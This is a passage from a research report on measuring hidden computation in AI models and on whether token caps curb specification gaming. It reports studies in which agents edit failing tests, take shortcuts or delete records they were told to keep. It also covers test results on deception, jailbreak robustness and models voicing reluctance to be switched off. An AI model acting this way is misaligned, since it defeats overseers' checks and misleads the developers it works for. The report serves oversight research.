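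Multiplying the number of denoising steps by the size of the canvas measures the computation better than the number of steps alone. A canvas holds 256 tokens, and an ordinary model would run 256 times to write that many, processing one new position each time. With 16 denoising steps, DiffusionGemma runs only 16 times, but each run processes all 256 positions, for a total of 4,096. It therefore runs a sixteenth as many times but does roughly sixteen times as much arithmetic. The token count is 256 for both models, and would still be 256 if DiffusionGemma used all 48 steps.

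A developer can also put loops inside the denoising steps, and the amount of computation then grows with both the number of loops and the number of steps. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rose with the number of loops, and that repeating a few early-middle layers worked best. The layer comparison used a model with only 170 million parameters.

Some of DiffusionGemma's hidden work is easy to inspect. Engels and colleagues restricted the vectors that pass between steps to the eight most likely tokens at each position, and the model did as well as before on mathematics, science and programming tests. Most of the likelier candidates matched or resembled the final text at the same position or nearby. The intermediate states therefore seem to be mostly drafts of the final text, and a developer can save and read them. Engels and colleagues warn that this depends on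 how DiffusionGemma was built and trained, and that later models could be harder to read.

### What to log and what to cap

The table lists what a developer could record for each design, with the largest model among the tests described here.

| Design | What to count | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | All tokens, including pauses | 8 billion parameters (Ramji and colleagues) |
| Coconut | Tokens plus latent steps | GPT-2 (Hao and colleagues) |
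| Looped transformer | Layer passes, added up over all tokens | 54 billion, not counting embeddings (*SMELT*) |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | Tokens plus extra passes over the prompt | 1 billion (Wang, Cai and colleagues) |
| Text diffusion | Denoising steps times canvas size | 26 billion (Engels and colleagues) |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record these numbers. Customers of a closed model usually can't, because usage reports list only tokens.

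A developer who caps thinking tokens on a looped model should also fix the number of loops. Otherwise, whoever runs the model can add loops to recover some of the lost computation. A cap on total layer passes would also prevent this.

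## Measuring the computation between readable tokens

Comparing an ordinary model with a looped one, or with one that takes latent steps, requires a common unit. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a system can perform without passing through readable text.

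The three work at Google DeepMind and developed the measure to help people oversee models. People can read what a model writes, so oversight depends partly on how much reasoning the model can do between readable tokens. The measure is also relevant to token counts because it gives an upper limit on how much step-by-step work can go into a single token.

### The longest unreadable path

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. It treats a computation as a circuit, in which each gate performs one simple operation and passes the result to other gates. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. They use this measure because, although counting layers would be simpler, it isn't obvious what counts as a layer. For example, a normalization step, which rescales a vector, may or may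 not count as one.

Operations that can happen at the same time add only one step to the depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but four of them can happen at once, then two, then the last one, so the depth is 3. A sum of n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, so adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions but has a depth of 20.

In this version of the measure, a gate can add, multiply or compare two numbers, or apply a function to a single number. A model's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, regardless of how the developer programmed the model. Without the size limit, a table listing the right output for every possible input would make any model look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large model is probably infeasible, so researchers describe one circuit that works and publish its depth as an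 upper bound.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. The hidden units then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
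| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The first hidden layer has only one input, so it has nothing to add. Each later part adds four numbers, which takes a depth of 2. The longest path therefore has 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 gates.

For a language model, the circuit covers the whole run, with the token from each forward pass feeding into the next. The analyst then marks which nodes are readable. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two readable nodes that passes through no other readable node. If every token is readable, no such path is longer than one forward pass, however many tokens the model writes.

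### How depth grows

The table shows the upper bounds that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, each at its maximum context length.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, because much of the difference comes from wider layers. In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens and have a depth of 169 each. The other four attend to the whole context and have a depth of 181 each. The input and output steps add 48. Doubling the context would add 8 to the total depth.

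They released a program that calculates such bounds in seconds, though its results are about 28 percent higher than the ones they calculated by hand. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which they take as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But their mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, and they calculated its depth for a context of 512 tokens instead of 128,000, so the mixture-of-experts design may explain little of the difference.

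Growth rates show the effect of a design change more clearly. In the next table, L is the number of layers, D is the width of the internal vectors, T is the number of tokens in the context, and K is the number of latent steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which carries an unreadable state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
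| Latent reasoning, as in Coconut | L × K × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that persists between requests | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

In an ordinary transformer, longer text adds very little depth to the unreadable computation. In a recurrent network, the path of unreadable computation can run along the text, so its depth grows with the number of tokens. In a latent-reasoning model, the path can go through all the layers again at every latent step.

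### Which text counts as readable

All of these results depend on which nodes the user marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user but suggest two ways to make it. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node's content. The other is to look at what training optimized the node to do.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) turns the second suggestion into a rule. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a first version in September 2026 and the full paper in November. Under this rule, text counts as readable if it is rooted in natural language, which requires three things. First, the model must have started by learning to imitate material that people understand, such as prose, code or images. Second, later training must not have added new kinds of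 output, apart from a few tokens with a fixed meaning, such as an end marker. Third, the model must not have been modified to treat its tokens as a different kind of data. A system that translated its internal vectors into English words and back at every step would fail the third condition, even if the words looked like ordinary reasoning.

They add that training must not send corrections backwards through the tokens the way it does through a model's layers. Otherwise, training could turn the tokens into something useful to later layers but meaningless to a person.

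The table applies the rule to changes that developers can make to an ordinary reasoning model.

| Change | Effect on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning or a length penalty | None |
| Absorbing written steps into the layers, as with the multiplication model | None |
| Running all the layers k times per token | Multiplies it by k |
| Reasoning in an invented vocabulary | Multiplies it by the number of invented tokens |
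| Coconut's latent steps | Multiplies it by the number of latent steps |

A looped model can be far deeper than the table suggests if all its loops share one store of the results that attention uses from earlier tokens. In this variant, which Geiping and colleagues proposed, the first loop for a new token can use what the last loop produced for an earlier token. The unreadable path therefore runs through the whole text, and its depth grows with the text's length.

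Some recurrent models need less depth than their design suggests. Mamba, for example, normally passes a hidden state from token to token, but it can compute the same result in parallel with only a modest increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues count the depth of the parallel version, even if the developer runs the sequential one.

The two versions differ on models that feed back a blend of several likely tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the blend readable, because it consists of ordinary tokens and training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues wouldn't, because the model never saw such blends in its original training. Over 1,000 steps, such a model would have the depth of a single forward pass under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version and about a thousand times that under Sheffield and colleagues'.

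The Redwood rule also assigns DiffusionGemma a high depth because vectors pass between its denoising steps, even though Engels and colleagues could interpret much of what those vectors contain. Sheffield and colleagues base the rule on how a model was built, not on what researchers can decode today. They welcome work like that of Engels and colleagues but expect it to become less effective as models grow.

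### Calculating the Redwood version

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width, S is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. Most of the depth comes from long sums. Four of them depend on the width, and one runs over the context. The 17 is made up of 7 for a sum over the 128 numbers in an attention head, 2 because one part of each layer is four times as wide as the rest, and 8 for the remaining operations.

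Take a model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. These are 2¹³ and 2¹⁷, so the depth is

64 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 64 × 86 = 5,504

Doubling the context raises the depth to 5,568, and doubling the width raises it to 5,760. Doubling the number of layers, or running all of them twice, raises it to about 11,000. If the model takes 1,000 latent steps before it writes a token, the depth is about 5.5 million.

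These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones for Gemma, because a gate in the Redwood version can do more. It can apply any function that takes two 32-bit values and returns one. Multiplying two numbers by fixed weights, adding the products and applying ReLU takes three gates in a row in the first version but only one here. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 instead of 4,490. Comparing the figures directly would make the 64-layer example, at 5,504, seem shallower than Gemma 3 4B, at 6,206, although it has almost twice as many layers.

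Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. Depth in these models has grown roughly in proportion to the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If that continues and training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, depth would take three to four years to double. Running every layer twice would double depth immediately.

### What depth leaves out

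Opaque serial depth is an upper bound on the serial computation a model can do between readable tokens, so it doesn't measure how much the model actually does. The 64-layer model has the same depth when it recites the alphabet as when it plans a chess move. The deep-thinking ratio is an attempt to measure how much of the available depth a model uses for each token. Depth also doesn't measure how good the computation is. The two copies of GPT-2 Small trained to multiply without writing out the steps had equal depth, but only one could do it.

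Some depth is irrelevant to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a small normalization procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, and each use adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. The procedure handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so it could not contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call counting this depth a flaw in their definition.

Depth increases very little with a model's width. Doubling the width of the 64-layer model roughly quadruples its arithmetic per token but adds less than 5 percent to its depth. Parallel samples add no depth, so best-of-256 has the same depth as a single answer, apart from any depth the selector adds. A thousand agents that exchange written messages also have the depth of one agent. To capture some of the computation that depth misses, Sheffield and colleagues suggest a second measure, the largest amount of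 arithmetic done by any group of models that communicate without readable text.

Reinforcement learning can turn a model's reasoning into fragments that no person can follow, but the Redwood version deliberately still counts every token as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this so that a company can calculate the depth from the model's design and training plan before training it. They considered requiring the reasoning to stay legible, but that would give companies a reason to train the text to look like clear English, which could make it a less faithful account of what the model computes.

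A low depth means that long chains of reasoning have to pass through tokens. It doesn't guarantee that people can follow the reasoning, so someone still has to check what the tokens mean.

### Combining depth with the token count

A token count and a depth per token together limit how long a chain of dependent steps a system can carry out. For an ordinary model,

longest chain ≤ depth of one forward pass × number of tokens generated one after another

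The count includes the thinking tokens and the visible answer. When there are several calls, it includes only the tokens on the longest branch. The table applies this count to variants of the 64-layer model, excluding the selector in the third row.

| System | Tokens generated | Longest unreadable chain | Longest chain overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass per token | 10,000 | 5,504 | 55 million |
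| All layers run twice per token | 5,000 | 11,008 | 55 million |
| Best of 16 parallel samples | 160,000 | 5,504 | 55 million |
| 1,000 latent steps, then a written answer | 100 | 5.5 million | 6.1 million |

The first two systems can do equally long chains of work, although one writes half as many tokens as the other. The last system writes the fewest tokens and has the shortest chain, but it writes no readable tokens during about nine-tenths of that chain.

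A cap on depth limits the extra loops and latent steps that a token cap allows. A depth cap alone doesn't limit how much the model writes, though people can read that text. Using both caps sets a known maximum length for the whole chain, excluding the work of outside programs, which Sheffield and colleagues don't count as part of the AI system. Like a cap on the longest branch, the two caps together don't limit the number of parallel attempts.

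### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Earlier that week, the technology publication *The Information* had reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) collected the reactions for *Fortune*. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". Several others worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

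OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This doesn't confirm that the models use loops. Kahn writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which would imply that Astra uses some. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from the same week, quotes a passage from Pachocki that doesn't mention loops, and the post's figure of three or four loops is a guess. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still attributed the looping to "some reporting".

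Part of the alarm came from misunderstanding the technique. Kahn's article describes the final answer as the only readable output of a looped model. Raschka objects that a looped model can write out its reasoning like any other. A model that runs its 22 layers twice gets 44 layers of processing per token, so it may need fewer written steps. A larger model without loops might also need fewer.

Pachocki's comparison is also hard to check. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's design, and Pachocki's post doesn't explain how the company measures depth. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public, which rules out GPT-4. GPT-4 also dates from 2023. If OpenAI's more recent models were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, as Sheffield and colleagues think plausible, Astra could be two or three times as deep as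 its predecessor and Pachocki's comparison would still hold.

Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood paper, raised a different objection. The statement could be true of a model whose number of loops is a "dial", set low for now, which OpenAI could turn up with little or no further training. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could easily deploy Astra with much greater depth and whether that would improve its performance. He would be far less concerned if more loops wouldn't help much. Published results give some reason to expect little benefit, since the gains in most looped models fade after a few loops, but all of those models are small. Anyone can examine the design of an open-weight looped model, such as Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, but OpenAI would have to answer Greenblatt's questions about Astra. According to Kahn, Pachocki promised to share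 more about Astra's architecture.

### How low a useful limit must be

Even with an exact figure for Astra, it would be unclear what depth is safe. Before the dispute, the researcher Fabien Roger proposed that an AI relies mainly on text if it performs no more than 100,000 serial operations without producing words. He estimated that one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so this threshold would allow 250 loops. But the number of loops allowed depends heavily on what counts as an operation. If a pass has a depth of 5,504, as in the 64-layer example, the threshold allows only 18.

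The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks limits of this kind are far too loose. The circuit complexity experts Irving had asked so far agreed that a depth limit is useful only if it is very low. Irving calls a depth limit in the hundreds a "fake bound". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* assumes Irving means hundreds of layers, since existing models already perform more than a hundred serial operations per token.

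Theory supports part of Irving's argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely accepted conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve some planning problems that deeper ones can. But these results define a shallow circuit as one whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so we can't use them to determine which plans fit into 5,504 or 11,000 operations.

Experiments may be more informative. The same post cites a study of tasks that models complete without written reasoning, with task length measured by the time a person needs. Among open-weight models, those with 1.3 times as many layers completed tasks twice as long. At that rate, a model with twice as many layers would complete tasks about six times as long, which is a large change. The post's author, who worked on the study, warns that other differences between the models may explain part of the trend and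 that loops probably help less than new layers.

### Astra's token use

GPT-6 Astra uses fewer output tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 42.4 percent of ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while Sol succeeded on 30.3 percent and used substantially more output tokens. On a set of more recent flaws, Astra scored 39.0 percent to Sol's 5.5 percent, again with far fewer tokens. OpenAI says that a turn limit held Sol back on the second test and that Sol reached 11.5 percent under looser limits. The announcement's text gives no token totals for either test.

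Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, reports total output tokens per task. On its general index, Astra at maximum effort averaged 27,000, compared with 78,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and the two models tied. On its index of coding agents, Astra used a third as many tokens per task as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 62 to Sol's 55. Astra still cost customers about 15 percent more per coding task than Sol, because each of its tokens costs 2.5 times as much.

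In these sources, OpenAI does not credit the saving to loops. Astra may be larger than Sol, or OpenAI may have trained it longer or penalized length more heavily. Astra may also do less work per task. On a set of office tasks, Artificial Analysis counted 24 turns per task for Astra and 45 for Sol, and Astra's rating was lower.

OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the model to avoid detection. It attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributes the decline to more intelligent models, not to "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear and think greater depth could be a significant part of it.

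We can't tell how much serial computation the saved tokens represent without knowing the depth of both models. If Astra is as deep as Sol, a third of the tokens allows a chain of computation a third as long. If Astra is three times as deep, the chain can be as long as Sol's, but people can read it at only a third as many points.

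## Whether fewer tokens mean milder behaviour

Even if the token count measured how hard a model searches, with no work hidden in larger weights, parallel samples or latent steps, a developer would still need to know whether a model that searches less behaves more mildly. A token cap limits how long the model can look for a plan, but mildness depends on which plan it carries out.

### Why a cap might help

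If an extreme plan is hard to find, a shorter search is less likely to find it, just as fewer samples are less likely to include a rare answer. If a model considers one plan per 100 tokens and 1 in 1,000 plans is extreme, cutting its reasoning from 20,000 tokens to 2,000 lowers the chance of finding an extreme plan from 18 percent to 2 percent.

The same reasoning applies to flaws in the objective. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played the word-guessing game Wordle on a computer that also held a file with the solution. The file was hidden at one of six levels, from easily accessible to encrypted and buried among many folders. On average, agents cheated less at each harder level. Two of the five models cheated in every run at the easiest level and never at the harder ones. A token cap might also reduce cheating by making the solution harder to reach, though this experiment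 didn't vary the token budget.

Lower effort can also make an agent less ambitious. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tested agents that try to improve how other AI models are trained. The share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm itself rose from 8 percent at the lowest effort level to 64 percent at the highest. At low effort, the agents mostly adjusted settings and logging. But the improvements in results came from changing the algorithm, so low effort held back useful work too.

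### Why a cap might not help

Capping reasoning tokens doesn't change the model's goal, and some extreme plans are easy to find. If each plan has an independent 30 percent chance of being extreme, a model that considers two plans has a 51 percent chance of finding at least one extreme plan. Such plans can also take very little text to carry out. For example, a model trying to reduce complaints may need only one tool call to delete the complaint form.

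Checking a plan against the rules also takes tokens, so a tight cap may cut off the part of the reasoning trace that would have shown that the plan breaks one.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, describe how the effect of more reasoning depends on why models exploit flaws. If models do so by instinct but reason in broadly aligned ways, more reasoning should lead them to reconsider. If they reason their way into exploiting flaws deliberately, more reasoning should make the exploitation worse.

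### Making a failing test pass

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to make all the tests pass for a program that counts the days between two dates. One test correctly expects 366 days for a period that includes 29 February, but the program returns 365, so the test fails. The table lists four ways to make the test pass, with illustrative token counts. The last column applies the length penalty R = A − λn, with A = 1 when all tests pass and λ = 0.0001.

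| Action | Tokens | Program correct? | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the expected value in the test to 365 | 50 | No | 0.995 |
| Return 366 for these two dates only | 150 | No | 0.985 |
| Return an object that counts as equal to any number | 2,000 | No | 0.8 |
| Fix the leap-year rule | 6,000 | Yes | 0.4 |

A cap of 7,000 tokens allows all four actions, and a cap of 3,000 rules out only the real fix. A cap of 1,000 also rules out the elaborate trick, but the agent can still edit the test. A cap can allow the fix and rule out a cheat only if the fix takes fewer tokens than the cheat, and here the fix takes the most. If the bug were a wrong sign that took 300 tokens to fix, a cap of 500 would allow the fix and rule out the elaborate trick, but it would still allow the two short cheats.

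A length penalty in training makes the problem worse. Suppose the real fix always works, and the developer catches some of the edited tests and gives them A = 0. The fix then earns more on average than editing the tests if the developer catches any edits at all, but with a length penalty the developer has to catch about 60 percent of them.

Real agents do edit tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the task descriptions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. They told the agents to stop and report flawed tests, and not to modify them. On tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, GPT-5 still cheated 76 percent of the time when one expected value was wrong. Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods, such as creating objects that compare as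 equal to anything.

The reasoning models ran at medium effort or with a budget of 4,096 thinking tokens, so agents can cheat on a modest budget. The main experiment used only one setting for each model, so we can't tell whether a smaller budget would have changed how often they cheated.

Agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on a hard task, even a shortcut may require the agent to understand the code. A tight token cap might therefore prevent some cheating in complicated programs, but an honest fix would need the same understanding.

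*BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that agents cheated less when the datasets were larger. It attributes this to more data making the honest solution easier to find, and to agents taking the shortcut more often when it is the easiest way to get a high score. If that is right, a cap on reasoning tokens that makes honest work harder to finish could increase cheating.

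### Cheating at different effort levels

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied effort directly in eight settings they built, where a model can score well by doing something its developers didn't intend. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service agent can improve its ratings by withholding the link to the rating page from unhappy customers.

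The tests covered six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant a budget of 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. The other models used their own low and high settings.

Overall, all six models exploited the flaws more often at high effort than at low effort, though the error bars for the two effort levels overlapped in three of them. The effect was largest in OpenAI's models. But every model exploited the flaws less at high effort in at least one setting. In the sales setting, for example, more effort led the Claude models to record fewer invalid sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more.

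The two Claude models could also run without reasoning, and their exploit rate was then the highest or tied for the highest. Their behaviour was therefore mildest with a small reasoning budget rather than none. The experiment may understate how much a cap helps against exploits that are hard to find, because the researchers deliberately chose exploits that don't require strong capabilities.

Training had a clearer effect than reasoning effort. In four pairs of open-weight models, the version with more reinforcement learning on reasoning exploited flaws 32 to 170 percent more often than the version it came from. Limiting tokens at run time doesn't remove what a model learned in that training.

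The largest difference between effort levels comes from *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). The study ran eight recent models on tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software problems. The original files for these tasks include the project's history, which can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at extra-high effort. Sun and colleagues call this a shortcut, not a rule violation.

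They then removed the history and blocked most internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to look up answers online on 9.1 percent of tasks at low effort and 68.2 percent at extra-high effort. At extra-high effort, it solved 77.3 percent of the tasks in the original environment and 59.1 percent in the corrected one, so some of its apparent skill came from the shortcut.

The agent ran only once per task at each level, but the jump is too large to be chance. The reported percentages fit a set of 44 tasks, which would mean that the number of tasks in which the agent read the official fix rose from 7 to 33. This is good evidence that lower effort can reduce one kind of shortcut in one model. It doesn't show that the model thought of the shortcut less often at lower effort, because longer runs also give an agent more chances to look through the files. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level,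 the average run grew from 14.7 model calls at low effort to 28.4 at extra-high effort.

A limit on steps may work similarly. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between a coding agent's measured score and its real performance widened as the step budget grew, much as it can in best-of-n when the selector is flawed. The number of tokens per step varies, so a step limit isn't equivalent to a token limit.

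### More checking isn't always more caution

Higher effort produces more checking. Sun and colleagues counted Claude Sonnet 5's verification steps on terminal tasks. On tasks it passed at both the lowest and highest effort levels they annotated, the average rose from 6.6 steps at the lowest to 12.3 at the highest. On tasks it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5.

These checks mainly test whether the agent has succeeded, rather than whether its actions are allowed. In one task, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort did more checking but also rewrote a project's history and removed a record it was supposed to preserve. Its lower-effort run passed. This is a single case, but the maximum-effort run's behaviour is close to what mild optimization is meant to prevent.

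*SpecBench* also tested retrospection, in which an agent looks back over its work. This didn't reliably reduce cheating. One version lowered the rate from 78.5 to 59.1 percent on one set of tasks but raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on another.

### Did the budget change anything?

An experiment on thinking budgets is informative only if the budget changes how much the model thinks. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 either 32,000 or 4,000 thinking tokens per request. The median session for writing a first program used 17,800 thinking tokens with the larger budget and 18,600 with the smaller one. The model took many turns and thought for only about 400 tokens in each, so it rarely came near either limit. If a researcher found no difference in the model's conduct between these two budgets, the result would not show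 whether a cap that does restrict thinking affects conduct.

An effort setting can also change more than the amount of thinking. According to *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), higher effort led to more tokens in about the same number of turns on τ²-bench, a test of agents that use tools, but to more turns on SWE-bench Verified. When the number of turns rises too, we can't tell whether a change in behaviour came from more thinking or from more chances to act.

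Switching reasoning off can make an agent act more. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning setting, Sun and colleagues found that it averaged 5.4 model calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off. A developer who switches reasoning off to make an agent do less might instead get about four times as many calls.

### Honesty and manipulation

Longer reasoning seems to make models more honest. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something, such as a raise lost by admitting that a colleague did the work. They told open-weight models from three families to deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences before choosing. Without deliberation, the models favoured the honest option about 80 percent of the time. Deliberation made them more honest, and longer deliberation generally increased the effect.

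The arguments in the trace don't fully explain the effect. A second model read traces with the decision removed and correctly predicted the first model's recommendation about 97 percent of the time when it was honest, but only 53 percent of the time, about chance, when it was deceptive. Rewording the dilemma or sampling another answer also changed deceptive recommendations much more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that deceptive answers are less stable, so generating more text tends to move the model away from them. A tight cap would give the model less text in which to move away from deception. However, the experiment measured which option a model recommends, and an agent might act differently.

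*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models wrote more reasoning tokens when the prompt told them to answer untruthfully. The instruction caused both the dishonesty and the longer traces, so the result doesn't show that capping reasoning tokens would make a model honest. A model may need the extra tokens to work out which answer is false, or to act against its training.

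More reasoning can also help a model resist manipulation. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that many kinds of attack on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini succeeded less often when the models had more computation for reasoning. In many cases the success rate approached zero, though there were important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit in smaller open-weight models. But when an attacker could see the intermediate reasoning, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

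### Harmful requests

Results on harmful requests are mixed, even within one model family. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) sent 2,000 harmful requests to Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, and used another model to judge the answers.

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

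*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) also found more misaligned answers with thinking on, in four Qwen3 models. But *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer and only the smallest and largest ones less safe. The studies used different requests and judged the answers differently, which may explain the disagreement. Because of thinking leakage, the comparison also isn't purely between reasoning and no reasoning.

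A moderate cap that removes only the later part of a reasoning trace may make little difference to whether a model refuses or complies. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a short opening part of the trace usually determines this, and that later thinking rarely changes it.

Refusing harmful requests also doesn't show that a model optimizes mildly. The model might refuse every request for help with a crime and still edit a test to finish a legitimate job.

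### Attitudes to being switched off

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied what models say about being switched off. They asked multiple-choice questions, such as how the model feels about a plan to unplug it, and varied the amount of reasoning they requested, with budgets of up to 16,384 tokens for Claude models.

As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 percent. The share rose from 72 to 76 percent for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at about 71 to 72 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference when it answered without reasoning, but with a large reasoning budget it often expressed reluctance, while also questioning whether the reluctance was real.

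A cap would therefore lower the rate of these statements in Claude Sonnet 4, but perhaps not any underlying tendency to resist shutdown. The model had no opportunity to prevent a shutdown, so the test doesn't show whether it would try to. Gema and colleagues chose this task for close analysis because its trends were clear. Most of the other safety questions gave flat or noisy results.

### Pursuit of a wrong goal or noise

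Even when long reasoning ends in an error, the model may not have been pursuing a wrong goal effectively. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate consistent errors from random ones with the formula

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the target, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Incoherence here means the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but its average answer is 10, so all the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1.

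Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science, programming and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. The difficulty of those questions could explain this, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was much more incoherent than the shorter half, with similar accuracy.

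But on the science questions, setting a larger budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A long trace in ordinary use may therefore be a sign that the model is struggling. Cutting the trace short wouldn't necessarily make the errors more consistent, even though errors are less consistent in ordinary runs with longer traces.

Combining 16 answers reduces the variance to about a sixteenth but leaves bias unchanged. Like voting, it therefore wouldn't stop an agent that edits the failing test every time.

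Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no meaningful flaws in the objective, so the experiments don't test the main worry behind mild optimization. They expect that with a badly specified objective, more capable models would fail mostly through consistent errors. Long reasoning could then lead a model to exploit the flaw consistently, even though it mostly produced noise on these tasks.

### Less cheating without less usefulness

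A useful token cap would reduce exploitation of a flawed goal much more than it reduces honest success. None of these experiments shows that a cap can do this. To find out, researchers would need to run the same agent on the same tasks at several enforced limits, with and without an available exploit, and compare how quickly cheating and honest success fall as the limit tightens.

Sun and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they varied effort in environments with and without the official fix. But they used effort settings instead of hard caps, and the only exploit was one kind of shortcut. They also found that starting at the lowest effort and moving to the highest only after a failed correctness check did at least as well as always using the highest. This suggests that low effort is enough for many tasks, but the method depends on a reliable check. If the agent can edit the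 test used as the check, a run that cheats at low effort will pass and get no further scrutiny.

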